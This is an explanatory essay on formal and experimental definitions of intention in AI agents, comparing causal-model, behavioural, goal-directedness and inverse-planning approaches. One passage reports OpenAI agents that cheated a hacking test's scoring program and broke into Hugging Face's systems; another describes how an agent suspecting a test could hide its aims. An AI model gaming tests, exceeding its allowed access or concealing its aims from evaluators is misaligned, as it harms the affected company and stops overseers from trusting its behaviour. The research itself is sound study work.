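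This safeguard does not work in the father's case. If the model has separate variables for injury and death, he intends to prevent the death and obliquely intends the injury. If it has a single variable for the child's condition, with the values unhurt, injured and dead, he intends to affect that condition, so the injury is no longer obliquely intended. He *directly* intends it instead, under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's clause about particular outcomes, because "injured" is the best value he thinks his action can produce.

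The 2021 version of *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* has a broader test of direct intent. An agent counts as aiming at a foreseeable result if he could have chosen an action less likely to cause it. The paper argues that courts already reason this way, for example when they infer that someone who fires a loaded gun at another person's head means to harm him. The test avoids the closeness problem, but by counting most side effects as aims. Under it, Bob directly intended to destroy Alice's car, and the plane owner directly intended to kill the passengers.

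A court might accept that result. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) argue in connection with AI systems that legal intent is a tool for allocating blame and managing risk, and has never been a simple report on inner mental states. They say courts routinely infer, impute or even invent intent. If they are right, a court can choose the rule that best allocates blame and manages risk, but we then learn less from its verdict about the agent's reasons.

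### What a definition for algorithms should do

The 2021 version of *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* lists twelve requirements, drawn from the law, for a definition of intent that courts and programmers could apply to software. Ward and colleagues consider seven of these and claim that their definition meets all but the one about side effects. The table compares their definition with Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's.

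| Requirement | Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner | Ward and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent foresees that its action can cause the result | partly | yes |
| The result need only be foreseeable, not likely | yes | yes |
| The agent's own beliefs determine what it foresees | yes | yes |
| Intent does not depend on success | yes | doubtful |
| An agent that intends an end also intends the necessary means | usually | usually |
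| Almost certain side effects can be indirectly intended | no, by design | no, by design |
| Intending the result of a future action requires commitment | not covered | partly |

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition falls short on foresight in the example of the sleeping user, whom the algorithm cannot influence. The example in which Bob's insurance claim is refused casts doubt on whether Ward and colleagues' definition makes intent independent of success. Both definitions can miss a necessary means if the reference set is too small. Ward and colleagues also treat an agent's policy as its commitment, but the agent may abandon that policy.

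Both definitions leave out indirect intent because a foreseen side effect is not among the agent's reasons. Ashton adds indirect intent as a separate category, which seems better than widening the definition of direct intent, because a court can then hold Bob responsible for destroying Alice's car without claiming that he set out to do so.

None of the seven requirements specifies which variables to use. The requirement about means comes closest, but it depends on the definition of "necessary". In the loop case, the man's death is necessary in the sense that the trolley never stops without it, but unnecessary in the sense that his body would stop the trolley even if he survived. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* seems to need the second sense. In its plane example, the passengers die whenever the bomb explodes and the owner collects the insurance, yet it classifies their deaths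 as obliquely intended and not as a means.

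## Testing intentions by changing the agent's surroundings

Every conclusion about Bob so far has depended on utilities that the modeller gave him. Nobody can look up the utilities of a real person or a trained neural network. But an observer who can change Bob's circumstances may not need them. She can guarantee him the insurance money whatever happens to the garage, tell him so, and see whether he still lights the fire.

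### From a calculation to an experiment

Ward and colleagues base a second definition of intention on this idea. They represent an agent by a *policy oracle*, Γ, which gives the policy that the agent would adopt under each possible intervention on a model M. The model need not contain any utility variables. Let π be the policy the agent adopts when nobody intervenes. As in the subjective definition, we look for a minimal set of variables Y, each with a minimal set of settings, that includes the outcome in question. But where the subjective definition compares expected utilities, this one requires only that the agent change its policy:

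Γ(M) ≠ Γ(M with Y held, in those settings, as it would be under π).

If the agent does change, it *behaviourally intends* the outcome.

Suppose Bob has the utilities from earlier, but the observer doesn't know them. If Bob hears that the money is coming anyway, he stays at home. If he hears instead that Alice's car will be destroyed anyway, he still goes ahead. From these two responses alone, the observer can tell that the money is his reason for acting and the destruction of the car is a side effect.

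This definition has no reference set, because the agent's own response determines the alternative. The modeller has one less choice to make, but the definition gives a verdict that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner wanted to avoid. Their philanthropist, Daniel, would switch to the rival program if his schools were guaranteed, but not if his clinics were, so under the behavioural definition he intends only the schools. To learn that he wants both, the experimenter would first have to withdraw the rival program, which amounts to choosing a reference set.

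### When behaviour matches reasons

Ward and colleagues prove that behavioural and subjective intention coincide under two conditions:

1. The agent is *robustly optimal*, meaning that its policy has the highest possible expected utility under every intervention.
2. The agent chooses π over the alternative only if π has strictly higher expected utility.

The proof treats the alternative as a baseline, such as doing nothing, and assumes the agent departs from it only to gain something. So if lighting the fire and refraining are equally good, Bob refrains.

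Holding outcomes at the values they would have under π makes no difference to an agent that follows π, so the expected utility of π stays the same. If the agent switches, its new policy must be at least as good as π because the agent is optimal, and this is what the subjective definition requires. Conversely, suppose the subjective definition holds, so that some alternative is at least as good as π once we guarantee the outcomes. An optimal agent must switch if the alternative is better, and condition 2 ensures that it switches if the two are equal. The same sets therefore pass both tests, provided the reference set contains the policies to which the agent might switch.

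If an agent isn't robustly optimal, the observer can miss a real intention or infer one the agent never had. The woman who keeps turning her key after someone fits a self-closing lock doesn't respond to the guarantee, so by this test she never intended to keep burglars out. Conversely, if the news about Alice's car upset Bob so much that he forgot about the fire, the test would imply that he had meant to destroy the car.

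Condition 2 matters when the agent loses no utility by acting. The video recommender gets utility when the user watches, and its utility doesn't otherwise depend on which video it shows. If we guarantee that the user will watch, all its policies become equally good, so it may keep showing addictive videos. An observer would then wrongly conclude that it never intended the user to watch. An experimenter could avoid this by attaching a small penalty to the current policy, so that the agent has a reason to drop it once viewing is guaranteed.

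The first condition is much harder to arrange because it covers every intervention, not only those in the experiment. It is still used as an idealisation. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) also defines agents as policy oracles and calls those that are optimal under every shift in their environment "robustly capable".

### Finding the agent, and what it values

Ward and colleagues acknowledge that behavioural intention applies to almost anything that reacts to change. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) sets a stricter standard, counting a system as an agent only if it would change its policy on learning that its actions now had different effects. A rock that happens to block a pipe is not an agent by this standard, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

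In their example, a mouse stands on the middle square of three and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, and a quarter of the time the mouse slips to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Choosing right gets the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

compared with 0.30 for choosing left.

Kenton and colleagues then give each variable a *mechanism variable*, which controls how it depends on its causes. For the mouse, these are its decision rule, the chance that it slips, and the chance that the cheese is in each location. The experimenter changes one of the two chances, gives the mouse enough trials to learn about the change, and checks whether its decision rule changes. She then repeats the experiment with one of the causal links cut.

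| What changes | Link cut | Does the mouse's rule respond? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Odds on the cheese's location | none | yes |
| Odds on the cheese's location | from choice to position | no |
| Chance of slipping | none | yes |
| Chance of slipping | from position to cheese | no |

The second row shows that the mouse adapts because of the effects of its choice, which makes the choice a decision. The last row shows that the mouse cares about its position only as a way to get cheese. Getting the cheese has no further effects to cut, so the mouse values it for its own sake. Cutting effects therefore separates means from ends, whereas the guarantee test counts both the burning garage and the payment as intended without distinguishing them. If a fire no longer led to payment, Bob would stop caring how easily his garage burns.

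Kenton and colleagues prove that, under five assumptions, their procedure correctly identifies the decisions, the utilities and which of them belong to the same agent. The assumptions include that agents respond optimally to every change and break ties in a fixed order, and that experimenters can make any variable depend on its causes in any deterministic way. Such changes are feasible in a simulation, but with people it is often easier to describe the change in words.

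Whether a system counts as an agent can also depend on where we draw its boundary. If a heater started to cool the room, an existing thermostat would not adapt, so the thermostat alone isn't an agent. But designers who knew about the heater would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat and its design process together are an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most policies learned by reinforcement learning, because the training process adapts but the finished policy usually doesn't. Changing the environment before training therefore tests what the training process selects for, while changing it afterwards tests what the finished policy responds to.

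Blocking an outcome can be as informative as guaranteeing it. Suppose we tell an agent that the action it just chose cannot achieve its supposed goal, offer it the remaining actions, and repeat. An agent with that goal should choose the best remaining action each time, and the number of rounds it passes gives a rough measure of how flexibly it pursues the goal. An ant that gets around an obstacle to reach sugar passes at least one round. If Bob learned that his policy no longer covered fire, he might flood the garage instead, which would show that he was willing to look for another way to get the money. Guaranteeing him the money would instead show whether it was his reason for setting the fire.

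### Trials on a game-playing agent and GPT-4

Ward and colleagues apply their behavioural definition to existing experiments on CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids enemies and obstacles to collect a coin. One agent had trained only on levels with the coin at the far right. When researchers placed the coin directly in front of it, the agent carried on to the end of the level. Ward and colleagues conclude that getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. Another agent, which had trained with coins in many places, did not head for the end when the coin was in front of it, so Ward and colleagues conclude that it intended to get the coin.

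The first conclusion is deliberately weak because the coin might still have been one of several reasons, and Ward and colleagues say that checking every set of outcomes would be infeasible. The intervention also doesn't quite match the definition, since the agent still has to pick up a coin placed in front of it. Crediting the agent with the coin at the start of the level would match the definition more closely.

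Ward and colleagues intervened on GPT-4's surroundings by adding a sentence to the prompt. In one case, a user who feared he was having a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin. GPT-4 told him to call the emergency services and not to treat himself. When the prompt also said that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 told him to chew an aspirin unless he was allergic. Ward and colleagues count this change as evidence that GPT-4 intended to cause the user to seek medical help.

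In another case, GPT-4 was instructed to make the user say "banana". When the user asked what to have for breakfast, it hinted at a long yellow fruit. If the user had already suggested a banana, GPT-4 agreed, but if the user had suggested an apple, it kept hinting. The apple is a useful control because it shows that naming just any fruit wasn't enough to stop the hints. In a third version, GPT-4 was told that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". It first steered the conversation towards monkeys, then moved on to the fruit once the user had said "monkey".

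These are early illustrations on single prompts. A language model can answer the same prompt in different ways, so two replies can differ even if its policy hasn't changed. Ward and colleagues assume that a difference in meaning counts as a change of policy. A stronger experiment would collect, say, a hundred replies each to the original prompt, the prompt with the ambulance, and a prompt with an irrelevant sentence of similar length, then compare how often each kind of advice appears.

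*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a more systematic design, which first tests what an agent can do and then makes controlled changes to its environment. The agent coped with changes that left the task equally difficult, and with goals that were only steps towards another goal. But it also responded to goal-like cues that were irrelevant to the task. An observer who relied on behavioural intention alone could wrongly conclude that the agent had a reason for such a response.

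### What the intervention tells the agent

One of Ward and colleagues' own trials gave a misleading result. A user asked GPT-4 to translate a foreign-language text containing dangerous instructions, and GPT-4 translated it. When the user added that he already knew how to do what the text described, GPT-4 refused. Taken literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to give him this knowledge, since it changed its response once he was certain to have it anyway.

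They offer two other explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised the subject of the text until the added sentence named it, much as Louis had not recognised his uncle. The sentence would then have changed what the model knew. Or GPT-4 may have recognised the subject all along, but the explicit mention changed its aims by making avoiding harm weigh more heavily against being helpful. Another prompt could name the subject without the user claiming to know about it. If GPT-4 also refuses that prompt, the supposed guarantee isn't what changed its behaviour.

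The difficulty is general because the agent has to learn about the guarantee to respond to it, but must not learn anything else that affects its choice. Suppose someone tells Bob that a scrapyard is going to crush Alice's car tomorrow. He wonders why anyone would tell him this, suspects that the person knows about his plan, and stays at home. By the behavioural test, he intended to destroy the car. A control could again help. If Bob also stays at home after an equally puzzling message about Alice's bicycle, the car's fate was not his reason for staying there.

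An agent that suspects a test can also do what it thinks the examiner wants to see. A clever agent that wanted to hide its aims could keep acting the same way after a guarantee removed its real reason for acting, or change its behaviour in response to a guarantee that had no bearing on that reason. Adding more guarantees doesn't solve this problem as long as the agent can recognise them as part of a test.

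The observer and the agent must also share a model of the situation. In CoinRun's original levels, an observer might describe the agent as getting the coin even though its policy responds only to where the level ends. If Bob doesn't believe the insurer's promise, the payment is guaranteed in the observer's model but not in Bob's, so he lights the fire as before.

The formal definition requires guaranteeing an outcome only in selected settings, which an experimenter can rarely do. For example, nobody can credibly promise Bob that he will be paid in just those cases where his wiring is sound. The GPT-4 trials instead fix the outcome in every setting, so they can suggest that a variable mattered to the agent, but not in which circumstances.

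### Measuring how goal-directed a system is

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) measure how goal-directed a system's behaviour is by how much better we can predict its actions if we assume that it pursues some goal than if we assume that it acts at random. They model an action's probability as proportional to exp(β × expected utility), where β represents how reliably the system picks the better option. They choose the β that best fits the observed actions, then compare the average log-probability of those actions under the model with the average under random guessing.

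Consider a simpler mouse, which smells where the cheese is and goes towards it 80% of the time. If getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it −1, the best β is ln 2, and the prediction also gives 80%. The score is

(0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2) − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.

A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions.

The score doesn't separate intended outcomes from side effects. Lighting the fire makes both the payment and the loss of Alice's car as likely as possible, so Bob scores 0.69 for the goal of getting paid and 0.69 for the goal of destroying the car. He also scores 0.69 for the goal of saving the car, because the measure gives the worst possible policy for a goal the same score as the best. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give the worst policy a negative score instead, but this would not separate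 the payment from the destruction of the car.

One test of the measure used a small grid world with a cliff and a gusty wind. A policy's score for the intended goal fell towards zero as the policy became more random. Enlarging the target from one square to four also lowered the score of an optimal policy, because success at an easy task is weaker evidence of a goal. The score stayed high when an algorithm searched for the goal that fitted best, because the agent always went to the nearest target squares and so looked as though it wanted only those. An experimenter could check by blocking those squares and seeing whether the agent went to the others.

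MacDermott and colleagues point out that the result depends on the chosen variables. Any deterministic policy looks perfectly goal-directed towards its own actions, so measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces would be uninformative. The score also describes behaviour only in the environment used for the measurement. On CoinRun's original levels, where reaching the end and getting the coin coincide, the score could not show which one the agent was pursuing. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions like those of Kenton and colleagues might distinguish true goals from spurious ones.

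A system can also perform badly because it lacks ability. To allow for this, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as

(actual performance − random performance) / (best performance given its capabilities − random performance).

For example, if random choices give towers averaging 15 cm and full use of the model's capabilities would give 16 cm, a model whose towers average 15.6 cm scores 0.6.

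Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, running each task 30 times for three, four and five blocks. In the simplest task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using measurements with a typical error of 10%. Other tasks required dividing blocks into two towers of similar height, sometimes with random disturbances and irrelevant text. The researchers tested each skill separately, then simulated how well the model would do in the larger task if it used those skills fully.

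Most models fell short of this standard. All of them took fewer measurements when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and built a poor tower without taking them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. In a further test, an encouraging prompt improved Gemini 2.0 Flash's performance, but not to the level its skills allowed, and telling it that the answer didn't matter made its performance worse.

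These results raise doubts about applying the equivalence theorem to language models. Ward and colleagues argue that GPT-4 is approximately robustly optimal because it adapts to many different tasks. But two later versions, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, built a specified arrangement almost perfectly when that was the whole task, yet did no better than other models when they also had to plan the arrangement. A model that doesn't respond to a guarantee may simply not be fully using what it knows. Another possible explanation, from Everitt and colleagues, is that developers trained models to keep their answers short, a goal that competes with careful measurement. Their experiments cover only one environment, and developers have since replaced these models with much more capable ones.

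### What a robust agent must know

Ward and colleagues support their use of behavioural tests with a theorem from *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024). It implies that an agent that does well under a large enough range of changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment. Such an agent and a well-informed observer would at least share the true model.

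Their proof recovers the model from the points at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose an agent gets a utility of 1 for carrying an umbrella in the rain or leaving it at home on a dry day, and 0 otherwise. We tell it that we will make it rain with probability *m* and otherwise leave the weather alone. If the natural probability of rain is *r*, the agent should start carrying the umbrella when

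m + (1 − m) × r = 0.5.

If the agent switches at *m* = 0.375, then *r* must be 0.2. Similar interventions on clouds or on a barometer would show which affects the rain. Richens and Everitt prove that, in almost all decision problems of the kind they study, an optimal agent's choices under all such mixtures determine the causal graph and probabilities for every variable that affects its utility. If the agent is slightly suboptimal, the recovered probabilities are slightly wrong, and the recovered graph may omit weak causal links.

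The theorem requires that changes in the environment can change the best decision, that the agent knows which change has occurred, and that it does well under every such intervention. It also assumes that the observer knows the agent's utility function, although behavioural intention was supposed to make this knowledge unnecessary.

Richens and Everitt also assume that the agent's decision doesn't affect any of the environmental variables on which its utility depends, which excludes the cases that matter most here. Carrying an umbrella fits this assumption because it doesn't affect the rain, but Bob's match does affect the garage. Ward and colleagues proved that an agent can intend an outcome only if the outcome lies on a path from its decision to its utility. In the problems that Richens and Everitt study, no environmental variable lies on such a path, so the agent can't intend any outcome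 in the environment.

Richens and Everitt assumed that decisions do not affect the environment mainly to simplify the proofs, and they expected their theorem to extend to decisions that do. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) cites a later paper whose title states this extension, *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves a similar result for agents that can pursue a range of goals. It also shows that an optimal agent that considers only immediate results need not learn how its actions change the state of the world.

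Even with the extension, an observer could lack some of the information that the definition of intention requires. The theorem recovers interventional probabilities, which generally do not determine counterfactuals. To hold the payment, in each setting, at the value it would have had under another policy, the observer needs the equations themselves. Bob's basic calculation does not require them, because his utilities add up and the averages are enough. They would matter if the value of the money to him depended on whether Alice had lost her car.

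### A motive reconstructed afterwards

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a test of hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days spent at OpenAI trying to understand what the agents had done. Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the same title says that the agents found a general way to cheat on the test within four hours, then worked for days to make the scoring program accept their cheats. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the investigators concluded that the agents' motive was to understand how the scoring program worked, though 7% of the transcripts they examined were spoofed. The agents might instead have been looking for the answers. To test this, researchers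 could run copies of the agents in a sealed replica, giving some the scoring program's code at the outset and others the answers. If only those with the code left the simulated Hugging Face alone, this would support the reported motive. If both groups did, the agents were probably after a high score by whatever means was available. The code and the answers would both have to be provided in a way that looked like an ordinary part of the task. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR, the research group behind the investigation, also wants such inquiries to establish whether an agent would have been willing to do something worse in other circumstances. The logs may contain hints, but they cover only the circumstances that the agents actually faced.

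## Inferring intentions from recorded behaviour

An observer who has only a record of an agent's actions has to infer the aims that would have made them sensible, because she cannot guarantee the agent an outcome and see how it responds. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) compare this inference with vision in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning*. Vision recovers a scene from an image, reversing the process by which computer graphics turns a scene into an image. Similarly, inverse planning recovers goals from the actions that planning produced.

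### Planning in reverse

The calculation uses Bayes' rule:

Pr(goal | actions, surroundings) ∝ Pr(actions | goal, surroundings) × Pr(goal).

The last factor, the prior, is how probable the observer thought the goal was before seeing anything. The factor before it, the likelihood, is how probable the actions would be for an agent with that goal. The likelihood comes from a model of planning. Baker and colleagues use agents walking through simple mazes. Each step carries a penalty equal to the distance covered, and standing still carries the same penalty as a step, so an agent does best by taking the shortest route. The agents choose noisily, using the formula from MacDermott and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness, in which a higher β means fewer mistakes.

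Suppose an observer thinks Bob has one of two aims, and gives probability 0.9 to his wanting the insurance money and 0.1 to his wanting Alice's car destroyed. Bob lights the fire while the car is parked beside the garage. If the payment would be worth 10 to him under the first aim and the loss of the car 8 under the second, lighting the fire has an expected value of 7 under either aim, and refraining has an expected value of 0.8. He is therefore equally likely to light the fire under either aim, so seeing him do it leaves the observer's probabilities at 0.9 and 0.1.

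Now suppose he lights it on a day when the car is away. Say that someone who wanted the money would do this with probability 0.8, and someone who wanted to destroy the car with probability 0.05, perhaps because he hadn't noticed that it was gone. Then

Pr(money | fire, car away) = (0.9 × 0.8) / (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.05) = 0.72 / 0.725 = 0.993.

If he had stayed at home that day, the probability that he wanted the money would have fallen to 0.18 / 0.275 = 0.65. Either choice is evidence of his aim because the two aims would lead him to act differently when the car is away. The observer could not learn which aim he had from fires set while the car was parked in its usual place, even from a hundred of them.

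How much she learns also depends on how many mistakes she expects. With the utilities above, a man who wanted only to destroy the car would lose 1 by lighting the fire on the wrong day. At β = 3 he would make that mistake about 5% of the time, and the fire would raise the probability that he wanted the money to 0.995. At β = 0.5 he would make it 38% of the time, and the fire would raise that probability only to 0.96.

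An observer can infer only the goals they have considered. Baker and colleagues describe a woman who walks down a street, pauses, turns and runs the other way. She may be wandering erratically towards her destination, she may have changed her mind, or she may have finished an errand, such as posting a letter, and rushed off to the next. An observer who allows each person one fixed goal must treat the turn as a mistake. Baker and colleagues therefore also use priors that let goals change or include subgoals. They call the problem ill-posed and say that solving it takes strong prior knowledge of what agents may have in mind.

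Their maze model also assumes that the agent sees its whole surroundings, so its beliefs match the facts. That assumption would mislead an observer in the earlier case where Bob is wrong about the insurer.

### Inferring desires, norms and intentions together

Knowing what someone wants is not yet knowing what he intended by a particular act. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues connect the two by giving the observer a range of influence diagrams, one for each combination of desires and norms that the agent might have. Their test of deleting nodes finds the intention in each diagram. If A is the observed action, I the intention, D the desires and N the norms, the rule is

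Pr(I, D, N | A) = Pr(A | I) × Pr(I | D, N) × Pr(D, N) / Pr(A).

A program estimates the probability of each intention by sampling. It draws desires and norms from the prior, works out the best policy for an agent who has them, and keeps the sample only if that policy includes the observed action. The share of kept samples that contain a given intention approximates its probability.

In their trolley cases, a man throws a switch, which saves whoever is on the main track and kills whoever is on the side track. He may follow a norm that all lives count equally or that loved ones count more. One version of their prior gives a 10% chance that he wants everyone dead. If he doesn't, there is a 5% chance, independently for each track, that he wants the people on it dead. He has a 55% chance of following the loved-ones norm, under which his brother counts as much as 30 strangers. The full model also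 varies these values at random, but without that variation one can do the calculations by hand.

| Main track | Side track | Probability that he intends to kill | Probability that he follows the loved-ones norm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| two strangers | one stranger | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| one stranger | two strangers | 1 | 0.55 |
| his brother | two strangers | 0.17 | 0.88 |
| two strangers | his brother | 0.21 | 0.17 |

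Under this simplified prior, only someone who wants people dead would sacrifice two strangers to save one. If the person saved is the agent's brother, the act has an innocent explanation, and the probability that the agent intends to kill falls to 0.17. In the last two rows, we can also infer his norm from the act, because the two norms recommend different choices.

The last row shows a flaw in the prior. More than half of the 0.21 comes from men who want the people on both tracks dead and also follow the loved-ones norm. The norm multiplies the brother's value by 30 even when that value is negative, so such a man wants his brother dead 30 times as much as he wants a stranger dead, which is unlikely for someone who values loved ones more.

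A single action can also reveal a plan. In another case, the trolley is heading towards one person on the main track. One switch diverts it towards five people on a side track, and a second can then send it onto an empty track. If a man wants to save lives, throwing the first switch makes sense only if he also means to throw the second, so an observer can infer that intention before he acts on it. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues therefore treat the first act as permissible.

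Researchers have also tried to estimate motives from real traffic. *Causal Discovery and Inference for Autonomous-Agent Interactions* (Howard, 2025) adds estimates of road users' momentary rewards to a causal model of how the users affect one another. The system performed about as well as an earlier version without those estimates.

### Different aims, same behaviour

Baker and colleagues also use the name inverse reinforcement learning, citing Ng and Russell (2000). A reward function that is zero everywhere makes any observed behaviour optimal, because an agent that values nothing is indifferent between all its options. Requiring only that the behaviour be optimal therefore always allows this useless answer. Assuming noisy choice rules it out when the behaviour is consistent, since an indifferent agent would choose at random.

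Some of the remaining ambiguity is harmless because it doesn't affect what Bob prefers. Doubling his utilities and halving β leaves every predicted probability the same, and so does adding a constant to the utility of every outcome.

Suppose Bob doesn't care about the insurance money but would enjoy seeing his garage burn, and values this at 8. Lighting the fire is then worth 7 to him and refraining 0.8, the same as when he wanted the money. If he lights the fire while Alice's car is away, that is evidence against his wanting to destroy the car, but an observer still can't tell whether he did it for money or for pleasure. To find out, the observer needs to know what Bob did on a night when he knew the insurer would contest the claim. Even a long record can't settle the question if it includes no such night.

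### Aims and errors

Suppose the record does contain such a night, and Bob lit the fire anyway. Perhaps he enjoys fires, or he may have wanted the money and forgotten what the clerk told him. The observer needs to know what sort of mistakes Bob makes to infer his aims from what he did, but she can't identify those mistakes without knowing his aims.

A *planner* is the rule that turns an agent's wants into behaviour. The observer sees the behaviour and tries to infer both the wants and the planner. In the formula for noisy choice, the probability that Bob lights the fire depends only on β times the difference in expected utility between his two options. That difference was 6.2, so the product is 6.2 if β is 1. The product is also 6.2 if β is −1 and Bob's utilities all have the opposite sign. A man who wants the money and usually chooses well therefore behaves exactly like a man who wants to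 avoid it and usually chooses badly. Other combinations of wants and planner also fit the same behaviour.

| What Bob wants | How he plans |
| --- | --- |
| the money | well |
| to avoid the money | by favouring whatever suits him worst |
| nothing | his wants have no influence on what he does |
| to perform exactly the actions he performs | well |

Neither more data nor experiments can separate these accounts, because for any set of wants, one can specify a planner that produces the observed behaviour in every situation, including those an experimenter arranges. The earlier ambiguity, about whether the agent wanted the money or the pleasure of the fire, was less serious because observing the agent on a well-chosen night could resolve it.

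*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) concludes that choosing the simplest account does not solve the problem either. Suppose we measure simplicity by the length of the shortest full description. Every account must contain enough information to generate the behaviour, and the account on which Bob wants nothing contains almost nothing else, so no account can be much shorter. The account on which he plans backwards needs only a couple more minus signs than the sensible one. The account that most of us would believe, in which Bob wants the money and sometimes forgets things, may well be longer than its rivals, because it must also specify which of his actions were mistakes.

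An observer who looks for independent evidence of a person's errors, for example by testing his memory, has to assume that he is trying to remember. Otherwise, a poor score doesn't show that he forgets things. The observer could also ask him what he wanted, but his answer is more behaviour, and relying on it means assuming that he knows his own aims and usually tries to tell the truth.

These assumptions about people are reasonable, as is Baker and colleagues' assumption that agents plan fairly well, since someone who reliably did the opposite of what they wanted would be unlikely to survive long. But the observer can't infer that assumption from the record, so she has to start with it. It can also mislead her when mistakes follow a pattern, as with the woman who keeps turning her key in a self-closing lock and so would appear to enjoy turning keys.

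The observer can still predict what Bob will do, because all four accounts lead to the same predictions. Bob's behavioural intention is also the same on all four, since he would respond to a guaranteed payment in the same way. But he was trying to get the money only on the first account. Ward and colleagues prove that behavioural and subjective intention coincide if the agent is optimal, but the observer cannot establish optimality from behaviour alone.

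### Aims without utilities

Compagno (2024), in *A Counterfactual View of Intention*, argues that we should find out why people act as they do before asking whether they acted rationally, rather than start from an ideal of rational choice. The method begins with a causal model, such as one in which oxygen and wood produce a fire, which produces heat and light. The researcher then marks the fire as something people *do* and the heat as something they *want*. Compagno calls the result a final model, after Aristotle's term for explanation by ends.

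This model implies that people won't light fires in rooms that are already warm. It also implies that, at a given temperature, they light fires as often in bright rooms as in dark ones. The comparison has to hold the temperature fixed because winter evenings are both cold and dark. A researcher who ignored this could conclude that people light fires to see by.

In *Identifying Intended Effects with Causal Models*, Compagno calls effects that accompany the intended one *confounding effects*. Suppose playing sport makes people lose weight, losing weight makes them fit, and being fit makes them live longer. Playing sport also lets them win medals. A researcher who thinks people play to be fit could be wrong in three ways. The players may care about an earlier effect (losing weight), a later one (living longer), or one on a separate branch (the medals). To test whether they play for medals, the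 researcher could bar some of them from competitions and see whether they train less. Effects on the same chain are harder to separate, because an intervention that stopped people from becoming fit would also stop them from living longer through fitness.

### The agent as an intervention

Compagno and Zennaro formalize this idea as an operation. They first explain why they don't simply add the agent to the causal model, using the example of a person who turns on a heater if the room would otherwise be cold. The weather also affects the temperature.

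If we treat the person's choice as a background variable, we can make the heater come on as often as the weather is bad, but not specifically on the days when it is bad, because the background variables are independent of one another. Even if we let them depend on each other, the model would not show what the person was trying to achieve.

We could instead add an ordinary variable for the intention, with arrows from the temperature to the intention and from the intention to the heater. The arrows would then form a loop, because the heater affects the temperature. We could also no longer distinguish how the room behaves by itself from how it behaves when someone intervenes, because we would be treating the person as one more mechanism.

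The loop disappears if we add time, so that an earlier temperature affects the later choice. This requires measurements at several moments, which the researcher may not have. Compagno and Zennaro want a method that also works on a table of unconnected observations.

Their objection about loops does not apply to Ward and colleagues' influence models, although they discuss those models under the same heading. The graph has no arrow from the payment to Bob's decision. Bob bases his policy on the payment he expects, and working that out adds no loop to the graph. Their objection to reducing the agent to a mechanism does apply, but it matters only to someone who wants to keep the undisturbed system separate.

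Their *intentional intervention* instead uses the two copies of a twin network. In one copy, the agent sets a variable X according to the value of a goal variable Y in the other, undisturbed copy:

X\* = f(Y).

The asterisk marks the copy containing the agent, and Y must be something that X affects. Together, the two copies form a *structural final model*. We observe the copy in which the agent has acted and have to imagine the undisturbed one, which is the reverse of an ordinary counterfactual. There is no loop, because arrows between the copies run only from the undisturbed one to the one containing the agent.

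Ordinary interventions are a special case in which f ignores Y and always gives the same value. Compagno and Zennaro compare their method with the three alternatives on seven criteria, and only their method meets all seven. They chose the criteria themselves, including the requirement that the method work without data collected over time.

### The heater

The weather and the heater are independent when no one intervenes. If records show that the heater was on mainly in bad weather, either the causal graph is wrong or someone has been adjusting the heater to keep the temperature steady. Such adjustments create the dependence because temperature is a common effect of the weather and the heater, and holding a common effect constant makes its causes depend on each other.

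Compagno and Zennaro simulated this with a weather variable that is 0 for bad and 1 for good, and a heater that is 0 when off and 1 when on. Without the agent, a separate fair coin toss sets each one. The temperature is their sum, plus a negligible amount of noise. The agent turns the heater on if the temperature would otherwise be below 0.5, and off otherwise. They drew 10,000 observations with the agent and 10,000 without. Using a standard statistical test, they found the weather and the heater to be dependent only when the agent was present.

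The rule itself is odd, as one can see by working through the four equally likely cases.

| Weather | Heater left alone | Temperature left alone | Heater with agent | Temperature with agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| bad | off | 0 | on | 1 |
| bad | on | 1 | off | 0 |
| good | off | 1 | off | 1 |
| good | on | 2 | off | 1 |

In the second row, the heater would have come on by itself and warmed the room. The agent sees that the room would be warm, so it turns the heater off. The room is therefore cold in a quarter of cases, as often as without the agent. The simulation shows that the method can detect an agent that responds to the temperature, but this agent prevents cold rooms no better than setting the heater by coin flip would. If the heater never came on by itself, the same rule would keep the room at 1 in any weather.

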